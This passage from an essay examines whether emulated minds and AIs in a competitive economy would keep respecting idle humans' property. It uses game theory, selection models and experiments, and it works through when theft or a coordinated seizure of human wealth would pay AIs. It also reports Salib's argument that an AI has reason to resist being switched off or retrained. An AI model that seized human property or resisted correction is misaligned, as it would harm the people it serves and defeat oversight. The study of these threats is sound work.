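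If competition keeps useful human traits, that is less reassuring for a retiree than for a music lover. An em who cares only about reproduction will leave the retiree's savings alone only as long as taking them would leave the em with fewer descendants.

The history of life is also a poor guide to minds without direct desires for things like food and company. Much of what was good in animals' lives presumably came from satisfying such desires, so minds without them might live much worse lives.

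In 2004 Bostrom raised two objections to this kind of optimism, which he called the Panglossian view, after the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide* who thinks everything is for the best. One objection is that past progress may have been luck. Suppose that on 99.9 per cent of the planets where life begins, it dies out before anyone can wonder about its prospects. Everyone who does wonder lives on one of the remaining planets and looks back on billions of years of success. They would see the same record if life nearly always succeeded, so they can't use it to work out how likely success was.

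Only creatures with minds can ask whether minds survive competition, so we shouldn't be surprised that they survived here. This selection effect weakens Hanson's argument but doesn't refute it, because miserable creatures could ask the question too. If most lives have been worth living, the selection effect doesn't obviously explain why, although it is hard to know whether a fish's life is worth living.

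Bostrom also objects that even if the rise of minds was nearly inevitable, the trend may not continue. His mindless outsourcers and joyless workers are examples of how it might end.

Hanson could accept both objections, because his post mainly argues against putting a single AI in charge to prevent competition. Even if competition's record is doubtful, relying on it might still be better than relying on an untested AI. But that record shouldn't give anyone much confidence that a particular trait, such as respect for other people's savings, will last.

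### Play and art as advertising

Play and art might survive even if they produced nothing, because they can show what someone is capable of. Only a fit peacock can bear the burden of an extravagant tail, so peahens who choose mates with such tails tend to get fit ones. People may write poetry and give expensive parties partly for similar reasons.

Bostrom sees three problems with relying on this. First, many of nature's displays exist to attract mates, but uploads can reproduce by copying. Second, advanced minds may have ways to prove their quality that use fewer resources. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on a borrower's Rolex, and an employer might learn more from an auditor who could inspect an em's mind than from any number of poems. Third, the displays that survive may not be worth having. Bostrom suggests that future signals could be more like a toad's croak than a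 nightingale's song, and Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying huge amounts of their own wealth.

Respect for an idle owner's property could be a signal too. An em who leaves a defenceless retiree's fortune alone shows potential partners that she probably won't rob them either, and the larger the fortune, the more convincing this is. But an auditor could make this signal worthless as well, by certifying that an em will never cheat her partners. They would then have no commercial reason to care how she treats retirees.

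### When competition produces cooperation

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) gave a more detailed defence of competition in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego. He argued that human values came from competition. A group that cooperates is much stronger than individuals who fight each other, so evolution favoured affection and friendship. It also favoured anger, which leads people to punish cheats, and envy, which makes them resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Societies then turned the lessons of cooperation into teachable rules, such as "thou shalt not steal". Competing AIs might develop similar values for similar reasons.

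Millidge also doubts that competition makes everyone alike. Plankton compete fiercely in a largely uniform ocean, yet they are very diverse. He attributes this partly to frequency-dependent selection. When one species becomes common, others do better by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage. If something similar happened among ems, the selection cost s would change as a value became rarer, and the value might settle at a stable share of the population. But this doesn't guarantee that any particular value survives. A retiree also needs more than a small minority of ems to be honest.

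He lists six conditions for competition to produce values like ours. Most of them might hold between working ems, but few would hold between an em and an idle owner.

| Millidge's condition | Two working ems | An em and an idle owner |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Often | No. Ems are far more numerous and think much faster |
| Both sides gain from dealing with each other | Yes, through trade | Only weakly. The owner's capital would work just as well for a thief |
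| Cheating is possible, and the parties can police it | Yes | The owner can't punish an em without help |
| Memory and reputation | Yes | Only if other ems care how owners are treated |
| Good communication | Yes | Poor. An hour's conversation lasts six weeks for an em at a thousand times human speed |
| Too little computing power to calculate when cheating pays | Probably | Less so. The em has a thousand hours to think for each of the owner's |

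Millidge notes that AIs might not meet the conditions even with each other. If they can read each other's minds well enough to make cheating impossible, they may have no use for values that exist to prevent it. They might also merge instead of trading, or care about so few things that they have little to trade. But he points out that even the most powerful agent can be weaker than all the others combined, so a coalition could still restrain it. An idle owner would benefit from such a restraint only if a coalition of ems had some reason to protect her.

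Several commenters on the transcript doubted that such cooperation would help humans. One agreed that competition had produced goodness in human evolution, but said that future cooperation doesn't have to involve humans. Another replied that goodness had developed among humans of similar power, and that our treatment of other species is not encouraging. For example, farmers cooperate well with each other, but this has done little to improve the lives of chickens.

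Another commenter argued that cooperation is fragile when it is only instrumental, because people easily drop habits they keep only for their usefulness. The commenter had used one kind of appointment calendar for five years and switched soon after someone suggested a better one. An AI that had learned not to steal only because stealing usually backfires could make an exception for idle owners as soon as it noticed that robbing them was safe. Ems may be more trustworthy at first, because they would start with whatever sincere scruples the scanned people had, but selection and self-editing could later remove those scruples.

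### A test for any trait

A trait's survival depends on whether it is productive in itself, inseparable from something productive, or merely inherited. Employers could test this by taking a thousand copies of an accountant, removing the trait from half of them, and comparing the two groups' work a year later. If the edited copies do just as well or better, the trait was merely inherited, at least for that job, and the employer has no reason to keep it.

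If the edited copies do worse, the trait may be productive in itself, or the edit may have damaged something else. Suppose daydreaming lowers an accountant's output by 1 per cent, but the same brain circuits also make her curious, which raises it by 5 per cent. Removing the circuits lowers her output by about 4 per cent, so the copies that daydream outcompete the edited ones. If engineers later learn to remove the daydreaming and leave the curiosity, the edited copies produce about 1 per cent more than the others. Daydreaming then starts to disappear, even though employers were right to keep it until then.

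Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Alexander is about how soon engineers could make such separations. Hanson thinks human abilities and habits depend on each other enough that employers will keep most of both, at least in the early em era. Alexander expects engineers to remove the unwanted parts almost at once. Nobody can edit a human brain precisely enough to tell who is right, and the answer probably differs by trait.

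By this test, honesty towards employers is probably productive in itself, while respect for an idle owner's property may survive only if engineers can't easily separate it from that honesty. Children learn a general rule against stealing, which suggests that the two traits are connected. But many people who would never steal from a colleague cheat on their taxes, so human minds can already keep the traits partly separate.

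The result of the experiment would also depend on where the employer ran it. In a city where thieves are never caught, copies willing to rob retirees would bring in more money than copies who aren't. If the courts reliably caught the thieves and seized their employer's computers, the honest copies would bring in more.

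## What it costs an em to respect an idle owner's property

How often courts would have to catch thieves to make honesty more profitable than theft depends on how much there is to steal, how much a thief can lose, and what an em must do, or refuse to do, to count as respecting property.

An em could respect human property in three ways. She might refuse to steal a retiree's savings herself. She might refuse to join other ems in seizing everything humans own, or to support a law that transfers it to ems. Or she might help pay for the guards and courts that protect it. An em could do any of these without the others. Many people who would never pick a pocket vote for higher taxes on the rich, and few of them would volunteer to guard a stranger's house. Each kind of respect also puts an em at a different disadvantage, so competition could remove one and leave another.

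### Stealing alone

Suppose an em has a chance to break into a retiree's account. If nobody catches her, she gains g. If the police catch her, she has to give the money back and also loses L as a penalty. When the chance that they catch her is q, theft pays on average if

(1 − q) × g > q × L

which is the same as q < g ÷ (g + L). If the account holds a tenth of what the em earns in a year, and the penalty is a full year's earnings, the right-hand side is 0.1 ÷ 1.1. Theft therefore stops paying once the police catch more than about 9 per cent of thieves.

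An em loses income by refusing to steal only if the police catch fewer than about 9 per cent of thieves. If they catch 5 per cent, an em who turns down one such chance a year gives up 4.5 per cent of her income (0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 1). If they catch 8 per cent, she gives up 1.2 per cent. If they catch 20 per cent, thieves lose an average of 12 per cent of their income and honest lineages gain on them. So Clara's rule against stealing could ruin her lineage or help it prosper, depending on what share of thieves the police in her city catch.

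The best thieves matter more than the average ones. An em who keeps her risk down to 2 per cent makes 7.8 per cent a year from theft, and she can make many copies of herself who are equally good at it. The police can copy their best detective too, so it is hard to say which side would gain more.

A tenth of a year's income is also very little to gain from theft. The retired couple with $40,000 a year receive almost 40,000 times as much as an em who earns little more than Hanson's dollar a year for hardware. An em who stole one year of their income and risked losing one year of her own would gain on average unless the police caught more than 99.99 per cent of thieves. A larger fine wouldn't solve this, because she would have no money to pay it.

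### Punishing the lineage

Copying makes penalties on individuals weaker still. If a copy made for a single day's work steals in the afternoon and sends the money to the rest of her lineage, a court that deletes her that evening takes away only the few hours she had left. Even if the loss counts as a full day's earnings, stealing a tenth of a year's income pays unless the police catch more than 97 per cent of thieves. An em who expects to live longer has more to lose, but her lineage can restart her from a copy saved that morning.

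The penalty therefore has to apply to the lineage. In *Thinking about the future*, a mailing-list message, Hanson (1996) confirmed that he expected the law to deter even a somewhat malicious AI from harming humans. In the worst case, he wrote, people would hunt it down and kill it. If that didn't deter enough, they might also kill all its kin, which he called "an ancient idea".

If a court would delete a lineage of a million copies for stealing the couple's $40,000, L rises to at least a million years of em income, and the theft stops paying once the police catch about 4 per cent of thieves. A fine might be enough for smaller thefts. If each member of a thousand-copy lineage must pay 1 per cent of a year's income, the lineage loses ten years' income, so stealing a tenth of a year's income stops paying once the police catch about 1 per cent of thieves.

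Such penalties could work even on ems who never think about them, because lineages that often produced thieves would shrink. The penalties would also give each lineage a reason to watch its own members. It could probably do this more cheaply than the police, since it knows how its members think and can test a copy before giving her access to anyone's money.

But deleting a million ems for what one of them did is a terrible punishment, and a rival could trigger it by bribing a single copy. A court might hesitate to delete a lineage that supplied a third of the city's lawyers. Judges would also have to decide who counts as kin, which isn't obvious if a lineage heavily edits a copy, sends her out to steal and then disowns her.

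Even harsh punishment does little to deter a lineage that is about to disappear. Once a newcomer bids the rent above what an older lineage can earn, all the older lineage's members will soon stop running even if they don't steal, so they have little to lose by trying to steal enough to pay the rent.

Humans couldn't carry out any of these sentences themselves, so other ems would have to. Those ems would need a reason to care about a retiree's account, such as relying on the same courts.

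### Taking everything at once

Ems acting together could take far more than any single thief. Suppose humans own 10 per cent of all resources and ems own the other 90 per cent. If the ems took everything, their share would rise from 90 to 100 per cent, which would increase their resources by about 11 per cent.

Wealth seized from idle owners wouldn't make ems better off for long, because the copying that Bostrom describes would bring average income back down to subsistence. There would then be about 11 per cent more ems, each as poor as before.

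Lineages that took part would still end up larger than those that refused. If half the lineages join and divide the proceeds, their resources rise from 45 to 55, while the abstainers' stay at 45. Once populations have adjusted to the new resources, the abstainers' share of all ems has fallen from 50 to 45 per cent. A scruple that reduced growth by 1 per cent per generation would take about twenty generations to lower their share by as much.

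This loss happens only once, however. After the seizure humans own nothing, so ems lose nothing by refusing to rob them, and nearly half of all ems could go on believing that robbing them is wrong. That belief can therefore last for a very long time after the property is gone, but by then it does not help the retirees.

Ems have more to gain from seizing human property when humans own more. Seizing it would double the ems' resources if humans owned half of everything, and multiply them by ten if humans owned 90 per cent, but would add only about 1 per cent if humans owned 1 per cent. Hanson expects humans to start with most of the wealth and then hold a shrinking share, so humans may be in most danger early on, provided that ems are already strong enough to win.

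A lineage also has to consider that the seizure might fail. Suppose that everyone who joined would then lose all they own, and that lineages care only about their expected resources. When humans own 10 per cent, ems risk 90 to gain 10, so joining is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 90 per cent. That threshold falls to 50 per cent when humans own half, and to 10 per cent when they own 90 per cent.

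The gain from seizing idle owners' property looks even smaller in a rapidly growing economy. If the economy doubles every month, ems' resources grow by 11 per cent in less than five days without any robbery, so ems would lose more than they took if a seizure stopped growth for a week. This should deter ems that care about total output, but it deters an ambitious lineage less, because the disruption also hurts its rivals and the lineage may keep a large share of the proceeds.

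Whether to join also depends on what other ems will do. If nobody else joins, a lineage that marches on the retirees' town will probably be destroyed. If everyone else joins, staying at home doesn't save the retirees and leaves the lineage about 10 per cent smaller than it could have been. Bank runs work similarly, since customers who would otherwise leave their money in the bank rush to withdraw it once they expect others to.

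Ems might find it easier than humans to form such expectations. In *Retiring Humans*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson complains that many people think only empathy stops workers from killing retirees and taking their things, overlooking economic reasons to respect property. A commenter replied that robots would have a clear characteristic to coordinate around, which no large group has in present-day societies. That seems a serious problem for Hanson's comparison between humans and pensioners, because ems can single out biological humans as a group, while young workers have no obvious place to draw the line between themselves and the old.

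### Voting and paying for guards

Ems could also take the property by law. Suppose a bill would confiscate what idle humans own and divide it equally among all ems. An em who votes against it still gets her share if it passes. If her vote defeats it, she loses her share, but so does every other em, so her lineage doesn't fall behind its rivals. Voting to protect humans' property is therefore one of the few ways to respect it with almost no selective disadvantage, even when a very large sum is at stake.

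This doesn't mean that ems will vote that way. Selection would neither remove nor create the scruple, and an em who wants money this year has an ordinary selfish reason to vote for the bill. An em who votes against it also gives up more if the bill's sponsors reward their supporters, for example with the confiscated land. An em who votes against the bill on principle and then refuses her share of the money loses as much as one who stayed out of a violent seizure.

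Paying for protection costs an em money every year, even when nobody tries to rob anyone. If an em gives half a per cent of her income to a fund that guards retirees' accounts, she falls behind ems that give nothing. Her contribution adds little to the retirees' safety, because she wasn't going to rob them and their protection against everyone else depends mostly on what other ems give. Competition would probably remove this kind of respect first.

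Human owners could pay for their own guards, and guarding a house would then be an ordinary job for an em. The retired couple could pay for the hardware of 400 em guards with $400 a year, 1 per cent of their income. But if the couple's fortune is $1 million, the guards could steal it and get $2,500 each, or about 2,500 years' wages, so the couple would also need some protection from the guards.

### Hawks, doves and owners

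Many animals leave each other's territory alone without police, courts or hired guards. If ems could follow a similar custom, respecting property might cost them nothing, because an em that broke the custom would get into fights.

The best-known version of this idea is in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, by the biologists Maynard Smith and Parker (1976). Two animals compete for something worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and if injured it loses C. A dove makes a show of strength but retreats if attacked. Two hawks have an equal chance of winning, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets V and the dove gets nothing. Two doves get V/2 each on average.

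A bourgeois player fights like a hawk for what it already has and acts like a dove when it is the intruder. Let V be 4 and C be 10, and suppose that each player is the owner in half of its contests. The average payoffs are then:

| Player | Against a hawk | Against a dove | Against a bourgeois player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Bourgeois | −1.5 | 3 | 2 |

Bourgeois players earn an average of 2 against each other, because the owner gets 4, the intruder gets 0 and nobody gets hurt. A hawk among them gets 4 when the other player is the intruder and retreats, but averages −3 when the other player is the owner and fights, so it earns (4 − 3)/2, or 0.5. A dove earns 1. It gets nothing when it is the intruder, and when it is the owner it keeps what it has only half the time because it won't fight for it. Neither can spread in a population of bourgeois players,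 so bourgeois is an evolutionarily stable strategy.

The custom also leaves everyone better off than a world without owners. If players can't tell who was there first, the population settles at 40 per cent hawks and 60 per cent doves, and both earn only 1.2.

Ownership can settle a contest even if owners fight no better than intruders and don't value the thing more. Maynard Smith and Parker called a difference that affects neither strength nor value an "uncorrelated asymmetry". They doubted that any real difference has no effect on either, but their point was that it can settle a contest without one. By the same logic, the reverse custom is also stable, because if everyone expects owners to retreat and intruders to fight, an owner who fights gets hurt. They called this kind of outcome "paradoxical", and it seems to be very rare in nature.

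### An owner who can't fight back

The bourgeois custom protects an owner because attacking her is dangerous. An intruder who fights a bourgeois owner gets −3 on average, while one who retreats gets 0. An idle human among ems that think a thousand times faster can't hurt an intruder, so the intruder gets 4 by attacking and still gets 0 by retreating.

An em could respect the property of other ems but take whatever it can from owners who can't defend themselves. Such an em, a discriminator, behaves exactly like a bourgeois em in every contest with another em, so it never gets into an extra fight. If the owner is an idle human in one contest out of ten, the bourgeois em earns an average of 2 in the other nine and nothing in the tenth, or 1.8 per contest overall. The discriminator earns 4 in the tenth, which raises its average to 2.2.

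If the rest of an em's income is worth 38 on the same scale, the discriminator ends up with 40.2 and the bourgeois em with 39.8. Respecting weak owners then lowers an em's total by 1 per cent. By the selection formula, that is enough to reduce the share of ems who respect them from 99 to 50 per cent in 457 generations. In the model, a discriminator can invade a bourgeois population, although a plain hawk can't. Ems could still respect each other's property perfectly throughout, so anyone who looked only at how ems treat each other wouldn't notice the decline.

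The retiree would be safer if ems couldn't tell which owners were weak. Suppose some human accounts have guards that always defeat an intruder and the rest have none. An em gains 4 by attacking an unguarded account and loses 10 by attacking a guarded one. Attacking at random is then worthwhile only if fewer than about 29 per cent of the accounts have guards (4 ÷ 14). Humans could therefore leave most of their accounts unguarded if ems couldn't find out which, but ems would have a strong incentive to find out. Humans might also hide property by owning it through companies run by ems, but ems could look for that too.

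### Owners facing intruders with nothing to lose

Even an owner who can fight may not be able to rely on the custom. The biologist Alan Grafen (1987) pointed out in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* that V and C depend on how everyone else behaves. If animals respect ownership, whoever wins a territory will probably keep it for a long time, which raises V. If animals can breed only on a territory, and vacant ones are rare, an animal that keeps retreating may never have offspring. Dying in a fight is then hardly worse than retreating, so C is close to zero.

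In the example, if C falls from 10 to 2, a hawk among bourgeois players earns 2.5 while they earn 2, and the custom breaks down. Grafen called this the "desperado effect", which arises when a custom creates a class of individuals who, from some point in their lives, will always lose under it.

A custom that favours older animals doesn't have this problem, because a young animal that waits can expect its turn. But a rule that favours humans over ems puts every em at a permanent disadvantage.

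That needn't make all of them desperate. Grafen thought animals could still settle less important disputes by ownership, and a prosperous lineage can do well without touching human property. The likely desperados are lineages that can no longer pay their rent, and an em economy will always have some of these if better-adapted newcomers keep arriving.

Animals with nothing to lose fight very hard. *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023) describes fights between newly emerged honeybee queens, at most one of whom can inherit the colony. They fight to the death even though they are probably related, so ems from the same lineage might not spare each other either.

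### Butterflies in Wytham Woods

For years the main evidence for a pure ownership custom came from the speckled wood butterfly, which Nick Davies studied near Oxford in the summer of 1976. Males waited for females in patches of sunlight on the forest floor. When another male flew into an occupied patch, the two spiralled upwards together for a few seconds, and then the intruder left.

Davies caught owners in a net and waited for other males to move in, which they always did. He then released the original owners. The newcomer won every time, even if he had held the patch for only a few minutes and the original owner had held it for hours. Davies worried that time in the net had weakened the original owners, so he also released some onto empty patches, and they quickly took possession again.

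In five cases Davies managed to slip a second male into an occupied patch without the first one noticing. When the two met, each behaved like an owner, and they fought much harder than usual. This is what we would expect from two bourgeois players who both think they were there first. Davies published the results in 1978 under the subtitle "the resident always wins".

Later work on the same species gave different results. Wickman and Wiklund (1983), in *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, filmed males fighting aggressively over sunspots, with encounters that averaged 50 and 85 seconds in the first two days. Leimar and McNamara cite field observations in which an owner who had left for a while usually won his patch back after a contest, and a cage experiment in which males fought longer if they had recently met females near the patch. Kemp and Wiklund,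 in *Residency effects in animal contests*, conclude that the butterflies don't use residency as an arbitrary way to settle contests.

Davies now largely agrees with this view. In an interview with Hari Sridhar for *Revisiting Davies 1978* (2018), he said he had accepted the idea of an arbitrary custom too quickly, and that ownership usually goes with some real difference in fighting ability. He still thinks the intruders he watched gave up because another patch would soon be free. Some researchers have suggested that owners win because sitting in the sun warms them, but later studies have cast doubt on that too.

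The butterflies were an unusually favourable case anyway, because a male who lost a patch could still mate. Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007), in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, put two males in a large cage with one big sunspot, let them settle who owned it, and then released a virgin female. The owner mated with the female in 82 of 127 trials and the loser in the other 45. A male who can still expect about a third of the matings has a reason to retreat and look for a mate elsewhere, which the researchers think may explain why losers don't fight to the death.

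Leimar and McNamara conclude that owners usually beat intruders because the owners are stronger or want the territory more. This is bad news for idle humans. They may want their savings more than any em does, since they would starve without them, but that helps them keep their savings only if they can fight for them.

### Students with tokens and scratchcards

People seem to follow an ownership custom when both sides lose by fighting. Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2020), in *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*, had 474 people, mostly students at a university in Rome, play a version of the hawk-dove game. They played 30 rounds in groups of six, and were paired again at random within the group each round. Each pair competed for 50 tokens, worth €1. If both played hawk, each lost 25 tokens. If only one did, that player got all 50.

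In some sessions, one player in each pair held the tokens before the contest began. The computer had assigned them at random, or the player had earned them by doing a tedious task faster or finding a hidden code first. Owners played hawk more often than intruders did, and this custom was strongest when owners had earned the tokens by working. In other sessions the computer labelled one player red and the other blue at random, and no clear custom appeared. In the model, a random colour should work as well as possession, so people evidently bring some idea of property to the game.

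But every owner in this game could hurt an intruder by playing hawk, and players kept changing roles, so nobody always lost. An idle human among ems cannot hurt an intruder and does not change roles with them.

Another experiment in Rome is closer to her position. *Thou shalt not steal* (Faillo, Rizzolli and Tontrup, 2018) tested whether people respect property when the owner can't do anything about a theft and nobody will ever know. Each of the 226 participants had five lottery scratchcards worth €1 apiece. Some had brought the cards from home, and others had earned them by moving 200 sliders on a screen to the right positions. A coin toss then let half of the participants take cards from a stranger or give the stranger some of their own.

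The researchers designed the study so that even the experimenters couldn't tell who had taken what. Participants made up their own codes, opened the stranger's envelope inside a privacy box, and replaced any card they moved with a piece of cardboard of the same size.

Only 17 of the 113 people who could take a stranger's cards, or 15 per cent, ended up with no more than the five they started with. On average, the 113 took about 2.7 of the stranger's five cards. The share who fully respected the stranger's property was between 11 and 13 per cent in three of the four versions of the experiment and 23 per cent in the fourth, where the owners had earned their cards and everyone received a smaller fee for turning up. Most owners expected to lose some of their cards.

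The takers did hold back, since they could have taken all five cards without risk. Faillo and colleagues conclude that people have some inner resistance to taking, but respect property mainly because of what owners and others would do to a thief. The stakes were only a few euros, and the instructions listed taking as a permitted choice. Someone who takes a scratchcard under those rules might never empty a pensioner's account, so the experiment probably understates how honest people are about larger sums. Still, if the first ems resembled these students, 15 per cent of them might start out with a rule as strict as Clara's, rather than the 99 per cent that the earlier calculations assumed.

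## Shared law as a reason to leave human property alone

Human retirees don't have to catch thieves themselves if ems already run courts that do it, and ems need such courts for their own business. An em accountant might rent a computer, lend money to a friend's firm and own a few shares, but these arrangements are worth something only if other ems will enforce them. If the same law covers retirees' savings, and ems can't stop enforcing it for retirees without weakening it for themselves, the accountant loses nothing by leaving those savings alone. She may even do better than ems who steal, because they risk losing the law's protection.

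Hanson argued on Overcoming Bias in 2009 that humans could prosper for a long time alongside vastly more capable robots if the robots keep the peace with humans by the same law they use among themselves. He compared robots to immigrants. A country gains from capable immigrants who keep the law, and its citizens needn't care much what the immigrants want, as long as they get it by trading. He thought shared law mattered most, and that both his students and experts at a workshop had missed this. Most of the students preferred weak robots that were short-lived and easy to kill, while the experts cared more that robots should have the right values.

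Most of the argument in Hanson's post depends on robots keeping to one law, but the post doesn't explain why they would. He mentions that newcomers in a democracy might vote to overturn the law, or revolt if they were very unhappy. A commenter added that the law would have to stop anyone from centralising power, since for thousands of years people with swords have used small advantages to oppress everyone else.

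On Overcoming Bias, Hanson compared humans to retirees. He also mentioned Mexico, which he thinks Americans have economic reasons not to rob. But Mexico has an army and makes things that Americans buy. A human who owns property among ems but does no work has neither advantage, so ems would need some other reason to include her in their law.

### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (last edited January 2026), suggests that the reason is fear that anyone who helps to rob one group of owners may be robbed next. Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He wants AIs to have the right to earn wages, own property and make contracts, because an AI that owns nothing has little to lose in a revolt. His argument is meant to hold even if humans do no work at all.

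Assadi asks why Americans don't expropriate Alaska, whose non-federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and they would win a war if Alaskans resisted. Every American outside Alaska would get about $3,000. Assadi grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks they hold back mainly because nobody would feel that their own property was safe afterwards. People would then work and invest less, so there would be less to buy with the $3,000.

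Assadi's historical example is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks seized factories and grain between 1918 and 1921. In episode 48 of AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI risk, he said that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war after a ruinous world war, so the policy can't account for the whole decline.

Filan objected that the Bolsheviks robbed people whose work the economy needed, whereas AIs could rob only idle owners and spare everyone useful. Assadi replied with an example of three types of AI, from A, the weakest, to C, the best. Type A does useful work today but will one day be obsolete, while still owning its savings. If the AIs have by then established that they may rob anyone who doesn't work, they could rob A too. Type A therefore has a selfish reason to defend human property now.

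The more humans own, the stronger this fear has to be to deter an em from robbing them. As with a seizure that might fail, an em who cares about her expected wealth should join the robbery if the added risk of later losing everything is smaller than the humans' share of all wealth. Deterring her takes an added risk of more than 50 percentage points if humans own half of everything, but just over 1 percentage point if they own 1 per cent. A fall in output would also deter her.

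But the risk of having their own property taken later deters only ems who own something. An em who spends all her income on rent has no savings to lose, and she stops running when she becomes obsolete, however secure property is. In a Malthusian economy, most ems might be in that position. Human owners would then depend on the lineages that had built up capital, and on whether those lineages controlled the police.

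Even a rich lineage can't prevent the precedent just by abstaining while others rob the humans. Fear of being robbed next gives it a reason to stop the others, but much less reason to abstain if it can't stop them.

Some minds may also not fear becoming obsolete, because they can always upgrade themselves. Assadi asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too, and Filan answered that engineers could design AIs to be easy to upgrade, which evolution never did for brains. They then discussed an economy in which AIs that will never be obsolete do 60 per cent of the work and weaker AIs do the rest. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might strike, or at least demand higher wages, if humans were robbed.

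Filan pointed out that the stronger AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. The rest of America couldn't replace Alaskans this way, because humans can't copy themselves. Assadi suggested that the weaker AIs might destroy their computers first, and that an economy may always need small, cheap minds for simple jobs. Filan's point seems especially serious for ems, since a lineage that copies itself freely can replace almost any striker it can imitate.

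### Trade between humans and AIs

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, make a similar proposal for a different reason. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*), they argue that AIs with basic legal rights would gain more from trading with humans than from attacking them. Salib explained in AXRP's *44* (2025) that how AIs treat us will depend partly on how we treat them, and that the law now treats them as their owners' property. A company has good reason to switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, and the AI has good reason to resist.

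Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side can attack or ignore the other. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if they had ignored each other.

Courts couldn't enforce a peace treaty between humans and AIs, because whichever side broke it could also destroy the courts. But courts can enforce small contracts. An AI might design a vaccine, for example, in return for computing time. In the model, each deal gives each side a payoff of 3, and the two sides can keep making deals. After 1,667 deals, each side has 5,001, which is more than it could have gained from a successful attack.

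Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that adding it would generally just mean the two sides need more deals. But discounting could also keep the total value of trade from ever reaching the 5,000 gained by a successful attack. If each deal is worth 99.9 per cent as much as the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000. Trade beats a successful attack only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent per deal, and that discount includes any risk that the relationship will end. Competition may make lineages patient, but it doesn't remove the risk that somebody else will start a war.

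Mutual attack is also a stable outcome of the game with contracts, because a side that expects an attack still does best by attacking. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights could help here too, by showing AIs that humans intend to trade.

There is evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have had less conflict between the two groups. In a randomised trial, giving Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks made them more likely to vote for peace. The second result is more encouraging for humans who own property but don't work, because people can hold shares without working for anyone. But a conflict might have lowered the value of the Israelis' stocks, whereas digital minds that robbed human owners would keep the assets they took.

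Salib and Goldstein concede that their argument fails once humans have nothing to offer, but they hope comparative advantage will delay this. Their example is Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Her accountant, Betty, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice still hires Betty, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. An AI might likewise hire humans to maintain its computers even if it could do the job better, because it has more valuable uses for its computing power.

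Whether an AI gains by hiring humans depends on what it is short of. An AI short of computer chips can gain, because humans don't need chips to live. But humans do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let them starve. In any case, comparative advantage might reduce the number of idle owners, if ems want to hire some of them, but it doesn't protect those who remain idle.

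Unrestricted copying is a further difficulty. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to reproduce, because a large population of copies that coordinated easily could lose its incentive to leave humans in peace. Hanson's em economy starts from copying without such limits. Assadi's argument therefore fits idle owners among ems better, since it depends on neither human labour nor limits on copying, though it does require someone to prevent theft.

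### Punishing those who don't punish

The bourgeois custom protects only owners who can fight. Other ems could fight on a retiree's behalf, but they need a reason to bother.

Imagine a town of 100 ems in which robbing a retiree brings in $10. Each em who punishes a thief pays 10 cents and costs the thief 50 cents. If all 99 other ems punish the thief, he loses $49.50, so theft doesn't pay. But an em who never steals and never punishes anyone saves 10 cents each time there is a thief to punish. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe this as a general problem with explaining cooperation by punishment. Punishers provide a public good, and cooperators who don't punish can exploit them. In the town, ems who don't punish would slowly displace those who do, and eventually theft would pay again.

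Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, study the general form of the ems' problem and show that a group can solve it by also punishing anyone who fails to punish. A shirker in the town then saves 10 cents and loses about $49. Once everyone obeys, nobody has to punish anyone, so being willing to punish is almost no burden. A lone em who stops caring about retirees gains nothing as long as the others would punish her for acting on it.

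The first ems might bring with them the necessary habit of punishing those who don't cooperate. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) note in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* that people do this even when they will never deal with the offenders again.

But the same mechanism can support almost any rule, as Boyd and Richerson warn with the words "or anything else" in their title. If the ems in the town punished everyone who didn't burn a $10 note on Mondays, and everyone who failed to punish the offenders, each em would do best to burn the note. They could enforce a rule that everyone must help rob retirees in the same way. An honest em would then give up her $10 of loot and lose another $49.50 in punishment, so her honesty would cost her far more than it would in a town with no rules.

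Either rule can last once it is established, so the outcome depends largely on which comes first and on what ems expect of each other. In the example, an em gains from theft when fewer than about a fifth of the other ems would punish it. If ems came to believe that most others had stopped caring about retirees, they might stop punishing thieves themselves, which would make the belief true.

There is some evidence that people enforce harmful rules. The experiment in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* slightly changed a well-known game so that contributing to the common pot was destructive. Many players contributed very little, but some contributed a great deal, and those who contributed tended to punish those who didn't. *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* describes a model in which harmful norms are just as likely to evolve as helpful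 ones, because a norm's spread depends on what the individual loses by it, not on whether the group benefits.

On the other hand, people may not be willing to enforce every rule. One study states its finding in its title: *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*. Ems copied from such people might hesitate to punish a neighbour for refusing to join a robbery. But to punish the robbers, they would also have to see robbing a retiree as a kind of defection, and they might not if they no longer thought of humans as members of their society.

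### Exceptions that set no precedent

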